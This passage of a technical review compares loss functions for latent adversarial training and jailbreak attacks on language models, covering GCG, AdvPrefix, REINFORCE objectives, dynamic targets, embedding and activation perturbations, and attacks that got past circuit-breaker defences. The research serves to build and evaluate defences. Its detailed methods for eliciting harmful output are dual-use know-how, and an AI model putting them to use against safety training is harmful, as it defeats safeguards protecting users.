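The untargeted attacker chooses δ₂ because it suppresses the refusal more thoroughly, while the targeted attacker chooses δ₁. If the developer trains on δ₂, the model learns to refuse even when its activations are scrambled. That may be useful, but it has little to do with compliance. The defender's away term, which penalises the harmful completion, contributes 0.05 to the loss at δ₂, compared with 0.92 at δ₁.

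Robey, Pappas and colleagues identified the same problem in image classifiers in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023). In a ten-class version of their example, one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the classifier is still right. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, so the classifier is wrong. The cross-entropy of the correct class is 2.21 under the first perturbation and 0.71 under the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first, which causes no error.

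Cross-entropy is still a sound loss for the defender. If it is below 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so no other class can be more probable. But a high value doesn't guarantee the attacker that the model has made an error. Robey and colleagues conclude that the two sides need different losses. For each wrong class, their attacker searches for the perturbation that most increases that class's lead over the correct one, then keeps the perturbation that produces the largest lead. If the best possible perturbation leaves the correct class ahead, no perturbation within the bound causes an error.

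A language model can give far too many wrong answers for an attacker to try each one. The attack in targeted LAT aims only for y_harm, so when it fails, another attack may still elicit a different harmful answer.

In the invented case, L_defence is higher at δ₂ than at δ₁, so the targeted attacker doesn't choose the perturbation that is worst for the defender. Refusal training with LAT is therefore not a zero-sum game, even though the two losses look like mirror images. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* instead presents LAT as a single min–max problem, in which the attacker raises, and the defender lowers, the loss on y_safe minus the loss on y_harm. This difference equals the logarithm of p(y_harm)/p(y_safe). The ratio is 4 under δ₁ and 5 under δ₂, so this attacker would choose δ₂, which produces nonsense, despite having a harmful target. A developer could therefore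 train on quite different perturbations depending on which formula they use.

This happens because the attacker's away term in the min–max version is log p(y_safe), which falls without limit as the refusal becomes less probable. Cutting p(y_safe) from 0.15 to 0.01 improves the attacker's score by 2.71, enough to outweigh losing nearly all the probability of the harmful response. In Sheshadri and colleagues' version, the same cut improves the score by only 0.15.

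### Which layers and positions the attacker may change

Sheshadri and colleagues settled on attacking four layers, evenly spaced through the network. The attacker optimises the four perturbations together to lower one shared loss, but each has its own bound:

‖δ_l‖ ≤ ε for every attacked layer l.

With a single bound on the combined length, the attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation in the weakest layer, and the model might learn little robustness at the others. Separate bounds for each layer prevent this, but they also allow a larger attack in total, since four perturbations of length ε have a combined length of 2ε. The advantage that Sheshadri and colleagues saw in attacking several layers could therefore come partly from the larger total perturbation, although they tried a range of bounds in every experiment.

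Ordinary length may not be the right measure of a perturbation, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A perturbation of length ε could be trivial in one direction and extreme in another. Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the directions before measuring length and found no clear difference.

The attack needs a bound. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an unbounded embedding attack still broke every model they had trained, so training can only aim at robustness within a limited distance. The developer hopes that this distance covers the changes real prompts can cause in the activations. The attacker finds nothing worth correcting if the bound is too tight, but a bound that is too loose lets the perturbation δ overwrite the request, which leaves the model with no useful way to respond.

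Restricting δ to the prompt's positions allows the same perturbation to be used when computing both p(y_harm | x, δ) and p(y_safe | x, δ). The program feeds the model the request followed by y_harm in one pass, and the request followed by the refusal, y_safe, in the other. The activations after the request differ between the two passes, and the completions seldom have the same length. A vector fitted to the fifth token of the harmful answer would therefore have no clear meaning at the fifth token of the refusal.

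The request's tokens are the same in both passes, and their activations don't depend on the completion because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The attacker can therefore find δ using one completion and the developer can train with the other, and δ is still the same change to the same activations. Restricting δ to the request's tokens also means that, after the first token of the answer, δ can influence the output only through attention to the request.

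### Versions for preferences and for unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also combined LAT with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference alignment that compares the model with a frozen reference copy. Let p₀ be the reference copy's probabilities and define

h = log[ p(y_safe | x, δ) / p₀(y_safe | x) ] − log[ p(y_harm | x, δ) / p₀(y_harm | x) ].

A positive h means that the model favours the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the reference copy does. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and a constant β, the two losses are

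L_attack = −log σ(−βh)

L_defence = −log σ(βh).

The attacker lowers h and the defender raises it. The reference copy never receives δ, so the attacker cannot change its probabilities. Minimising L_attack therefore means maximising p(y_harm)/p(y_safe), as in the min–max formula, and the DPO attacker would also choose δ₂ in the invented case. Unlike in the refusal-training version, any perturbation that lowers L_attack raises L_defence. The benign loss is the ordinary DPO loss on pairs of helpful and unhelpful responses, computed without a perturbation.

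Sheshadri and colleagues used the DPO version to remove backdoors (also called trojans). They assumed that the developer knows only vaguely what the backdoored model does when triggered, and took the harmful responses from a general preference dataset instead of from the model itself. The target therefore doesn't have to be an exact sample of the failure.

In unlearning, the developer wants the model to lose knowledge of a body of text, such as documents about dangerous biology. The attacker's loss then has only a toward term. For a text with tokens t₁ to t_n, the losses in the simplest version are

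L_attack = −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, δ)

L_forget = −Σⱼ log(1 − p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, δ)).

The attacker tries to restore the model's memory of the text, and the developer trains the model to predict the text badly despite the attack. A separate loss, computed without δ, preserves the model's performance on text it should remember. In this version, the attacker has no refusal to steer the model away from.

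For two other unlearning methods, Sheshadri and colleagues change the defender's loss and keep the toward-only attacker. One method trains the model toward a generic rewriting of the Harry Potter books and away from the originals. They could have used the rewriting for an away term in the attacker's loss, but they don't. The other method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model to map the unwanted text to a fixed random vector in activation space. The attacker still optimises the probability of text, while the defender's loss is computed on activations.

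### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues apply the perturbation to the token embeddings. Their inner attacker also has only a toward term:

δ* = argmin [ −log p(y_harm | x, δ) ], subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each token i.

They take y_harm from the targets of attacks on text, which are usually affirmative openings, so the training adversary inherits a target that often says little about the rest of the answer. Their first method, which they call CAT, then trains the model on

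L_CAT = −log p(y_safe | x, δ*) + log p(y_harm | x, δ*) − log p(y_b | x_b).

The loss has a toward term, an away term and a benign term. Mazeika and colleagues, who developed R2D2, had proposed a loss with the same three parts, and Xhonneux and colleagues mainly changed the kind of perturbation. They note that an attacker could instead make y_safe less likely, or that the developer could compute two perturbations, one for each term of the defence. They tested neither idea because a second search would add computation.

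The away term in L_CAT has no minimum, since log p(y_harm) can fall for ever. In early experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues saw it dominate the training until models stopped answering benign requests. They therefore give the toward and away terms a cut-off c. If a term's value is L′, the training uses L′ while it is above c and

0.999c + 0.001L′

once it is below. The term is continuous at c, but below that point its gradient shrinks to a thousandth, so the model has almost no incentive to go further. (The formula in their paper has the inequality the other way round, which would switch the term off while it was still high. Their appendix describes a threshold that clamps low values.)

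Their other method, CAPO, replaces the cut-offs with a fixed goal. It uses the quantity h from the DPO version and minimises

L_CAPO = (h − 1/(2β))².

If β is 0.25, CAPO's loss is zero at h = 2. The trained model under attack then favours the refusal over the harmful answer e² (about 7.4) times as strongly as the original model does without an attack. CAPO's loss rises again if h exceeds 2, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. Xhonneux and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the loss, which is correct for DPO but would push h away from 2 in CAPO.

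CAPO has no benign term. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the comparison with the original model is enough to keep the trained model from refusing everything. Like Sheshadri and colleagues, they leave δ out of the original model's probabilities. They found that including it made training unstable in the DPO setting. Their explanation is that the original model's probability of refusing without δ is already roughly the value they want, which makes it a sensible reference.

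### The disagreement over the away term

The defender can push down the harmful completion by minimising −log(1 − p), as in LAT, or log p, as in CAT. Both fall as p falls, but they apply pressure at different times. Consider a single token with probability p and logit z. If the other logits stay fixed, dp/dz = p(1 − p), and therefore

d(log p)/dz = 1 − p

d(−log(1 − p))/dz = p.

When the harmful token has a probability of 0.9, the CAT term, log p, pushes its logit down with a strength of 0.1, and the LAT term, −log(1 − p), with a strength of 0.9. When the probability is 0.01, the strengths are 0.99 and 0.01. The LAT term therefore mainly affects tokens the model is likely to produce, whereas the CAT term pushes hardest on tokens that are already very unlikely.

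By this calculation, −log(1 − p) seems better, but Xhonneux and colleagues tried it, following Mazeika and colleagues, and found that it gave a considerably worse trade-off. They could not obtain any model that was both robust and still reasonably useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same term and did obtain such models. The two groups' training also differed in its perturbations, refusals and harmful completions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the away term.

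How the program applies the away term, −log(1 − p), may matter as much as the term's form. Both papers define p as the probability of the whole completion. For a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the term and its gradient are then practically zero. If the program instead computes the term for each token and adds the results, as in the unlearning loss, the sum is about 460. Applying the printed formula literally to long answers would therefore make the away term ineffective, which might explain a failure to get robust models, though this is only a guess about what happened in the CAT experiments.

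*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses the log(1 − p) form but excludes any token whose log-probability is already below −5 (a probability under about 0.7 per cent). This threshold should change little, because the log(1 − p) form already has little gradient on such tokens. It matters much more with log p, which is why CAT needs one.

### An attacker without a harmful target

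Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, drop both the harmful completion and the away term. They argue that a fixed y_harm exposes the model to one narrow kind of failure, whereas real jailbreaks lead to many kinds, including role-play, hypothetical scenarios and code. They object similarly to training methods that remove the refusal direction, because they expect removing it to produce mainly direct compliance.

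The attacker optimises K unit vectors, v₁ to v_K. For each v_k, it adds a multiple of the vector at every token position in an early layer and measures the resulting change in activations in a later layer. It averages this change over a batch of harmful requests to get c_k. The attacker maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K].

A vector's c_k is large only if its effect is strong and consistent across requests, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the average. The nuclear norm is also larger when the vectors' effects differ. Two effects of length one have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles.

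The objective does not refer to harm or refusal. A shift towards nonsense could be as large and consistent as a shift towards compliance, so the attacker might still choose something like δ₂. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier findings that a model's behavioural decisions emerge in its deeper layers, and they check by experiment that the vectors elicit harmful answers. Sharing the vectors also makes a harmful reply better evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because a vector added at every position of every request can hardly contain the text of one particular answer.

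The defender's loss is simpler than in the other methods. The defender raises the probability of a refusal under each vector, with no away term, and adds a KL term for benign requests. Because the vectors aren't tied to particular tokens, Chen and colleagues can add them to benign requests too, and they train the perturbed model to answer those requests like the unperturbed original. Sheshadri and colleagues protect benign behaviour only without a perturbation.

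### How the training adversary is scored

In targeted LAT, the inner attacker scores y_harm by teacher forcing, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. A perturbation can therefore score well even if the model would refuse when generating its own answer under that perturbation.

Such a perturbation is a failure for someone who wants harmful text, but it can still be useful for training. Suppose that under δ the first token of a ten-token y_harm has a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine has 0.99. If the program computes the defender's away term token by token, the first token contributes 0.01 and the other nine contribute 4.61 each, or about 41 in total. Nearly all of the loss comes from positions the model wouldn't have reached by itself. The model therefore learns not to continue a harmful answer that has already begun, which is the situation an attacker creates by prefilling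 the opening.

Because of the same feature, a low inner loss is not evidence of a successful jailbreak, and a developer can't read an attack success rate from the training log. Measuring that rate requires attacking the finished model.

| | Stand-alone latent attack | Training adversary in LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To obtain a harmful answer, or to test whether the model will give one | To find perturbations under which the developer can correct the model |
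| Target | Usually an affirmative opening; sometimes a complete harmful answer or a judge's score | A harmful completion that the developer already has; in untargeted LAT, only the refusal to avoid |
| Away term | None in the prefix loss | Lowers the probability of the refusal in the refusal-training and DPO versions; absent from CAT and unlearning |
| Bound | Optional for an attacker who holds the weights | Necessary, and usually chosen by trial |
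| Do the weights move? | No | Not during the search, but the developer changes them afterwards with δ in place |
| How success is judged | A judge assesses the text that the model generates | Teacher-forced loss during training; other attacks and benign tasks on the finished model |

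## Experiments that change the target and keep the attack

The most direct way to measure the effect of a loss is to run the same attack with different losses. Researchers have mostly done this with attacks on text, and none of the experiments below perturbs embeddings or hidden activations. Conclusions about latent attacks therefore have to rest on why one loss beat another, not on the success rates.

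### Why a short opening is worth targeting

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why an opening of a few words can be a useful target. It compared safety-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from, giving both the same harmful answers and measuring the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at each position. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once the beginning of a harmful answer was in place, the tuned model predicted the rest much as the pretrained model did.

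Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, writing the first words of a refusal into the answers of pretrained models that had no safety tuning. The models usually went on to refuse, and the rate of harmful answers fell steeply. A model can therefore look safe on a benchmark even if tuning has done little more than make it start with a refusal, which they call shallow alignment. In the notation used for the prefix loss, shallow tuning lowers q, the probability of a compliant opening, but leaves u, the harmful share of its continuations, almost unchanged. An attacker who restores q then gets the rest of the answer without further effort.

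As a remedy, Qi and colleagues also proposed training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which lowers u. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that something similar had happened to newer models by late 2024. Under GCG with the standard opening, Llama-2 refused outright in 72 per cent of attacks and Gemma-2 in 4 per cent. But when the models did not refuse outright, 47 per cent of Llama-2's answers were harmful, compared with 12 per cent of Gemma-2's. Shallow tuning therefore describes Llama-2 well but Gemma-2 poorly.

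### Openings fitted to the model

In the AdvPrefix experiments, Zhu and colleagues kept GCG and replaced the standard opening with one chosen for each model and request. They ran every attack four times on 50 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. All 800 answers they labelled by hand came from attacks with the standard opening, where they had already found that a lower loss did not bring more success.

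The benefit of more optimisation also depended on the target. A longer suffix gives GCG more freedom, and it lowered the final loss for both kinds of target. With the standard opening, the success rate doubled on Llama-2, from 13 to 26 per cent, but it changed by less than four points on the three newer models and fell slightly on two of them. With the fitted opening, it rose by between 8 and 15 points on all four models.

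The table shows the results for the shorter suffix and a single fitted opening. The middle column, calculated here from the published rates, is the success rate divided by the share of attacks that avoided a direct refusal. It is a rough stand-in for u.

| Model | Attacks that avoided a direct refusal | Harmful share of those answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 28% → 30% | 47% → 80% | 13% → 24% |
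| Llama-3 8B | 54% → 76% | 24% → 72% | 13% → 55% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 52% → 82% | 32% → 55% | 17% → 45% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 96% → 83% | 12% → 51% | 11% → 42% |

On Llama-3, attacks with the new openings succeeded about 4.3 times as often as those with the standard opening. Fewer refusals account for a factor of 1.4, and better continuations for a factor of 3. On Gemma-2, the new openings led to more refusals, and the whole gain came from what the model wrote when it didn't refuse. By this measure, misspecification reduced success more than the standard opening's awkward wording did, although the two effects are hard to separate fully because an attack may avoid a direct refusal without producing the target. The new openings did not eliminate misspecification. On Llama-3.1, the share of attacks that ended in an unfaithful answer rose from 18 to 33 per cent, as answers that would have been refusals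 became off-topic or unrealistic.

The preprint of December 2024 gives several headline figures for Llama-3 from different experiments. The rise from 16 to 70 per cent is for the longer suffix. The rise from 14 to 80 per cent, reported in the abstract, is for a version of GCG that writes the entire prompt without including the original request. Both are fair comparisons because each changes the target but keeps the attack the same. Comparing 70 with 80 per cent, however, also involves a change of attack.

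The fitted opening also helped most on Llama-3. When GCG generated the whole prompt, the fitted opening raised success by 65 percentage points on Llama-3 but by only 12 on Llama-3.1, where the standard opening already reached 47 per cent. With AutoDAN, an attack that uses a language model's predictions to compose its prompt, success rose from 5 to 78 per cent on Llama-3 and from 51 to 60 per cent on Llama-3.1. The fitted opening raised success in every comparison, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the model, and a reader of the abstract alone would expect too large a gain.

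Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety tuning fails to generalise to openings it has not covered, and they recommend training on more varied ones. Latent adversarial training may have the same problem, because CAT takes its harmful targets from text attacks, which usually use an affirmative opening. These experiments don't test whether a model trained on one opening under perturbation resists others.

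### Rewarding the answers the model gives

Geisler and colleagues made a larger change to the loss, replacing the probability of a fixed opening with an estimate of the expected harm of the model's answers. They kept the other settings of GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD) the same. They attacked each of HarmBench's 200 standard requests once and used HarmBench's judge to score the model's greedy answer, up to 512 tokens long.

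| Model | GCG, prefix loss | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, prefix loss | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama-2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

With 200 requests, the GCG results on the two Llama models are far too large to be due to chance. The five-point gain for PGD on Llama-2 is a difference of ten requests, which could be due to chance.

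Each step with the new loss takes several times as long as a step of ordinary GCG, so its higher success rate could come from extra computation. To test this, Geisler and colleagues gave ordinary GCG ten times its usual number of steps on two models and compared success at equal running time, on 50 requests. On Llama-3, the new objective still succeeded more often over most of the range of running times.

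The loss combines up to four answers, and an ablation on Llama-3 shows which of them matter. Ordinary GCG, which targets only the affirmative opening, succeeded on 35 per cent of requests. Adding a random answer and extending the opening to a full-length answer left the rate at 34 to 36 per cent. Adding the most likely harmful answer the model had produced so far raised it to 56 per cent, and adding the greedy answer as well raised it to 73 per cent. The first and last figures match the main results on 200 requests, but according to the paper the ablations use 50, so the intermediate figures are probably less precise.

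The toward and away terms help explain the ablation. A random answer from a safety-tuned model is nearly always a refusal, which gives the attack something to move away from but nothing better to move toward. A harmful answer that the model wrote under attack provides a target that the model can produce and the judge rates as harmful. The last gain is a little harder to interpret, because the evaluation scores only the greedy answer and the final version of the loss includes that answer. Geisler and colleagues write that they avoided, as far as possible, design decisions that help only under greedy evaluation. Success rates over random samples would have been useful.

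They also trace a single attack on Llama-3 in detail. A randomly sampled answer was harmful at step 7, and the greedy answer was harmful at step 17. The affirmative opening became more probable until step 17 and less probable afterwards, so in this run the prefix loss would have risen while the attack was still making progress.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a defence that scrambles a model's representations when harmful text begins, had appeared to stop GCG almost completely. Against a Llama-3 defended this way, Geisler and colleagues succeeded on 2 per cent of requests with the prefix loss and 23 per cent with the new objective.

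The 50 per cent success rate in their abstract covers only requests for which they had already obtained a harmful answer from the undefended model. They used those answers as seeds for attacking the defended one. If the requests with seed answers were the 73 per cent that the new objective had broken on the base model, the attack succeeded on at least 37 per cent of all requests, counting every other request as a failure. That is still a serious result against a defence with an apparent failure rate of 2 per cent.

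A better comparison, in an appendix, combines the two changes of target. Geisler and colleagues used AdvPrefix openings, generated for the undefended Llama-3, both as fixed targets and as seed answers for their own objective.

| | Standard opening | AdvPrefix opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, fixed target | 35% | 70% |
| Llama-3, REINFORCE | 73% | 81% |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers, fixed target | 2% | 14% |
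| Llama-3 with circuit breakers, REINFORCE | 23% | 48% |

On the undefended model, a well-chosen opening does nearly as well as the objective that needs much more compute, and combining the two adds 11 points. On the defended model, a better opening achieves little by itself, and adding the objective more than triples the success rate. The 48 per cent is not marked as applying to a subset, so it is stronger evidence than the advertised 50 per cent. A plausible explanation for the difference between the models is that an opening chosen on the undefended model is a poor predictor of what the defended model will write next, while an objective based on sampled answers can adapt.

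The defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, as Geisler and colleagues acknowledge, so some answers that the judge counted as harmful may have broken down before they became useful. The attack clearly got past the point where the defence was supposed to intervene, but the success rate does not measure how much usable content followed. Embedding attacks also get past circuit breakers, so the weakness is not specific to this objective.

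### A target that changes during the attack

The ablation suggests that an attacker should target harmful answers that the model itself has produced. *Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is based on this idea. The attack samples varied answers from the model, uses a judge to pick the most harmful, and optimises the suffix for a few steps towards the opening of that answer. It then samples again with the new suffix and picks a new target. A later revision renames the method the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack (DJA).

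Within each round, the loss is still mainly the negative log-probability of a short fixed text, together with terms that keep the suffix fluent. But the text now comes from the model's own samples, so it is less overconstrained than a standard phrase. It is also less misspecified, because a judge has seen the answer that followed it. The first targets needn't be harmful. In one Llama-3 example from Xiu and colleagues, early targets were refusals, and a plainly harmful one appeared only in the eighth round. Each short optimisation shifted the model's answers enough for the next sample to contain something slightly more compliant.

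The revision reports success rates of 98 to 100 per cent for DJA on four models with AdvBench requests. Under the same cap on optimisation steps, GCG averaged 25.5 per cent, AdvPrefix 29 per cent and REINFORCE 52.5 per cent. These figures do not isolate the effect of the target, because DJA also uses a different search method and lengthens the suffix when progress stalls. GCG and AdvPrefix used a suffix of fixed length.

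The cap also matters a great deal. In the first version of the paper, Xiu and colleagues ran every method with its recommended settings, and GPT-4 judged AdvPrefix successful on 93 per cent of AdvBench requests for Llama-3, compared with 98 per cent for their own attack. In the revision, they gave AdvPrefix less than a third of its default number of steps and used a different judge. Its success rate on Llama-3 fell to 25 per cent, a 68-point drop that is larger than most of the differences between methods.

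The definition of success in the revision is also looser than it looks. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness (H), relevance (R), usefulness (U), non-refusal (A) and coherence (C), and an answer succeeds if

0.4H + 0.15(R + U + A + C) ≥ 0.6.

An answer can reach 0.6 without scoring high on all five dimensions at once, contrary to what Xiu and colleagues state. Full marks on the last four are enough even if harmfulness is zero. A judge would seldom give those ratings for a harmful request, but a harmfulness of 0.25, which the rubric assigns to a warning or to general, theoretical information, is also enough if the other ratings average 0.83.

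An attack counts as successful if any answer evaluated during the run passes. Even if an attacker made no progress and each evaluated answer had a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in 30 evaluations would be 79 per cent. In the largest test, DJA reached a 100 per cent success rate on all 40 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, but it had no limit on rounds and one request took 926 rounds. This is good evidence that a persistent attacker with the weights gets an answer that passes, but weaker evidence about how likely the final prompt is to produce one.

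In the revision, a different group partly replicates the REINFORCE result of Geisler and colleagues. REINFORCE roughly doubled or tripled GCG's attack success rate on Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. On Llama-3 it did worse, with 27 per cent against GCG's 42, whereas Geisler and colleagues had seen a rise from 35 to 73. The two experiments used different requests, judges and numbers of steps. The results may also differ because the capped runs often ended before the model had produced a harmful answer for the loss to build on.

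### Does the attack exploit its judge?

All these improvements depend on automated judges, which can mistake answers that only sound compliant for successes. In the sample that Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand, the judges never made this mistake with a direct refusal, but they did with subtler failures. In one, the model promised a tutorial and then stopped. In another, it treated a request about planting a bomb as a question about gardening. The judges from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, another standard test set, counted both answers as successes, while StrongREJECT counted only the second. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers built these judges on answers from older models, which mostly either refused or complied in earnest.

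StrongREJECT was the most accurate of the three, though its cut-off had been tuned on the same labelled answers. Zhu and colleagues wrote their own judge, which agreed with the human labels slightly more often on average. They used it both to select openings and to score the finished attacks, so an opening could have been selected because this judge scored its continuations too generously. They partly addressed this problem by repeating the evaluation with the other three judges, which showed similar relative gains. They also had a model compare each answer with one from a model without safety training. Answers obtained with the standard opening won about 10 per cent of these comparisons, and those obtained with the new openings won 30 to 50 per cent. People did not label the new answers in any of these checks. Zhu and colleagues also note that no model gave materially harmful information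 that wasn't already available on the internet.

The problem is more serious when the judge is also used to compute the attack's loss, because the attack then favors answers that the judge overrates. This can widen the measured gap between two objectives even if their true rates of harm are equal.

Geisler and colleagues accept that a judge's shortcomings affect their objective. They reply that a random selection of successful attacks shows no systematic problem, and that the attack will improve as judges do. Their check of the selected attacks is reasonable but informal, since they don't report how many answers a person would have rejected. The attack probably will improve with better judges, but that doesn't help to interpret results obtained with the judges of 2025.

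Their PGD experiments, which used one judge for the reward and another for evaluation, provide a better test, with mixed results. On Gemma 1.1 2B, less than half of the apparent gain remained under the second judge on answers of the same length, but most of it remained on longer answers. On Llama-3, the score from the reward judge was barely higher than with the prefix loss, at 60 per cent against 59. The second judge's score fell from 55 to 48 per cent on answers of the same length and rose from 57 to 69 only on longer answers, which is the gain reported in the main results. The attacker had never optimised text of that length, so judge exploitation is an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the reward did not measure it either. Both judges come from HarmBench and may make the same errors.

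Xiu and colleagues instead try to make the judge harder to fool. They discard repetitive text before scoring and rate several qualities separately. When they applied the same analysis to the other attacks, only 26 to 54 per cent of requests yielded an answer they kept as validly harmful. The hand labels in AdvPrefix also show that many nominal successes are empty. But Xiu and colleagues use the same GPT-4o scores to choose DJA's targets and to decide whether it has succeeded, and their only human check is a spot check reported without figures.

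Some of the measured gains, though probably not all, could therefore come from exploiting the judge, and nobody has measured how much. AdvPrefix uses a judge only to choose the target, not during the optimisation, and its fitted openings still produced large gains. On circuit breakers, the two objectives scored 14 and 48 per cent with the same openings and the same lenient judge. Hand-labelling a few hundred answers from each objective would settle the matter better than using another automated judge.

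### Gradients, candidates and latent attacks

GCG uses its loss twice in every step, first to shortlist token replacements and then to choose among the candidates. Geisler and colleagues swapped the loss separately in these two places on Llama-3. When they used the new objective to choose among candidates, the gradient of the ordinary prefix loss was good enough for the shortlist, and even random replacements beat standard GCG by a wide margin. The researchers attribute this to the many varied candidates GCG generates, which usually include a good one. The new objective's gradient also seemed to help when they used the prefix loss to choose, but most of the benefit came from choosing with the new objective.

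This matters for latent attacks because a latent attacker relies on the gradient and normally has no pool of candidates. The PGD experiments above are the closest to this situation. In PGD, the attacker relaxes each token into a weighted mixture of the vocabulary, moves along the gradient, and converts the result back into real tokens. The new objective improved PGD by 26 to 30 points on both Gemma models, but by only 12 on Llama-3 and 5 on Llama-2, compared with 38 and 24 for GCG. The sampled objective may therefore help a latent attacker less than the GCG results suggest, at least on the more heavily tuned models. But converting back to real tokens could have hidden some of the benefit, and a latent attack has no such step.

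The AdvPrefix results allow a rough prediction about fixed targets. Suppose a latent attack on Llama-3 uses the standard opening and, with thousands of coordinates to adjust, eliminates direct refusals. If 24 per cent of the answers are then harmful, the same share as among non-refusals under GCG, the attack succeeds 24 per cent of the time. GCG with a fitted opening reached 55 per cent with far less freedom. The 24 per cent prediction assumes that the perturbation δ affects only the opening. Since δ can also change the harmful share, testing the prediction requires an attack on the embeddings or activations.

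## Experiments that perturb embeddings and activations towards a chosen completion

A latent attack that targets the standard affirmative opening almost always makes the model write it. It is harder to establish what the model writes next and where that content comes from. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues showed that producing the opening takes little effort. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) looked for vectors that work on many requests and tried the attack on models trained to forget information. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured how much arbitrary text an attacker can make a model produce. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) perturbed the activations between layers, using only random noise in some experiments.

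| Experiment | Loss | What the attacker changes | Limit on the size of δ | Requests per δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues, 2023 | Cross-entropy of an affirmative opening | Embeddings of some or all prompt tokens | None | One |
| Schwinn and colleagues, 2024 | The same, or its average over many requests | Extra embeddings after the request | None | One or many |
| Fort | Cross-entropy of random tokens | Embeddings of the first tokens in the context | None | One to eight contexts |
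| Gu and colleagues, random version | None | Activations at one layer | Same mean and spread as the activation | Any, since the noise ignores the request |
| Gu and colleagues, gradient version | Cross-entropy of a short harmful opening | Activations at one layer | Same mean and spread as the activation | One |

### Reaching the opening

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues made Llama2-7B-chat begin a compliant answer to every request, using an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Using only the sign of the gradient cut the number of steps to about a tenth.

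The 2024 attack leaves the request unchanged and appends between one and twenty vectors, which the attacker optimises together. Schwinn and colleagues explain in their preprint that changing the request's own embeddings risked overfitting the target and degrading the text. The new attack took nine steps on average to get an affirmative answer. In the published version, they report average times of 1.1 to 1.4 seconds per request, while every text attack they timed took more than three minutes.

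### How much text a perturbation can dictate

Fort's experiments help explain why the opening is so easy to attack. He drew both the context and the target at random from the vocabulary, so nothing the model had learned would make the target likely. He added a perturbation, with no limit on its size, to the embedding vectors of the first *a* tokens in the context and optimised it to lower the cross-entropy of the target. The models were small, with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had no safety tuning.

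For each setting, Fort estimated t_max, the target length at which the model gets half of the target's tokens right. The table gives his results for Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors have 2,048 coordinates. The last column, calculated for this report, adds up the tokens across contexts.

| Vectors the attacker controls | Contexts sharing the perturbation | t_max per context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 17 | 134 |
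| 1 | 4 | 34 | 136 |
| 1 | 2 | 71 | 141 |
| 1 | 1 | 124 | 124 |
| 2 | 1 | 262 | 262 |
| 4 | 1 | 511 | 511 |
| 8 | 1 | 910 | 910 |

The total roughly doubles with the number of vectors and hardly changes when several contexts share one vector. Fort summarises this as

t_max = κ f a / n,

where a is the number of vectors, f the fraction of their coordinates that the attacker may change, n the number of contexts, and κ a constant for each model. Across the Pythia models, an attacker needed about 15 to 24 coordinates for each output token. The other models needed more, up to 48 for Phi-1. Wider vectors generally gave a higher κ, although the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia had wider vectors than the 1.4-billion one and a lower κ.

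Changing text gives an attacker much less control than perturbing activations. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort had to replace about eight input tokens to determine one output token, while a single perturbed vector determined 24. This made the latent attack about 200 times as powerful per input token, though a better search than his greedy one might narrow the gap. On the same model, κ stayed the same with up to about 100 tokens between the perturbed vectors and the target, and fell slowly beyond that.

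"Dictate" slightly overstates what this measures. Fort gives the model the correct preceding tokens at each position and counts how often the model ranks the next target token first. If the model generated freely, its first mistake would change the context for everything after it, so the text an attacker can dictate exactly is shorter than t_max.

Even so, given these results, a trigger rate of 100 per cent for affirmative openings is very weak evidence that a model's safety tuning was poor. If the Pythia ratio held for Llama2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, one extra vector would be enough for a t_max of roughly 160 to 270 random tokens. An affirmative opening is perhaps 15 tokens long and far more probable than random text. An attacker with no limit on δ should therefore be able to force such an opening out of almost any model of this size, however good its safety tuning.

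### The objection from unbounded perturbations

A complete harmful answer raises the same problem, because a large enough δ could supply the answer even if the model didn't know it.

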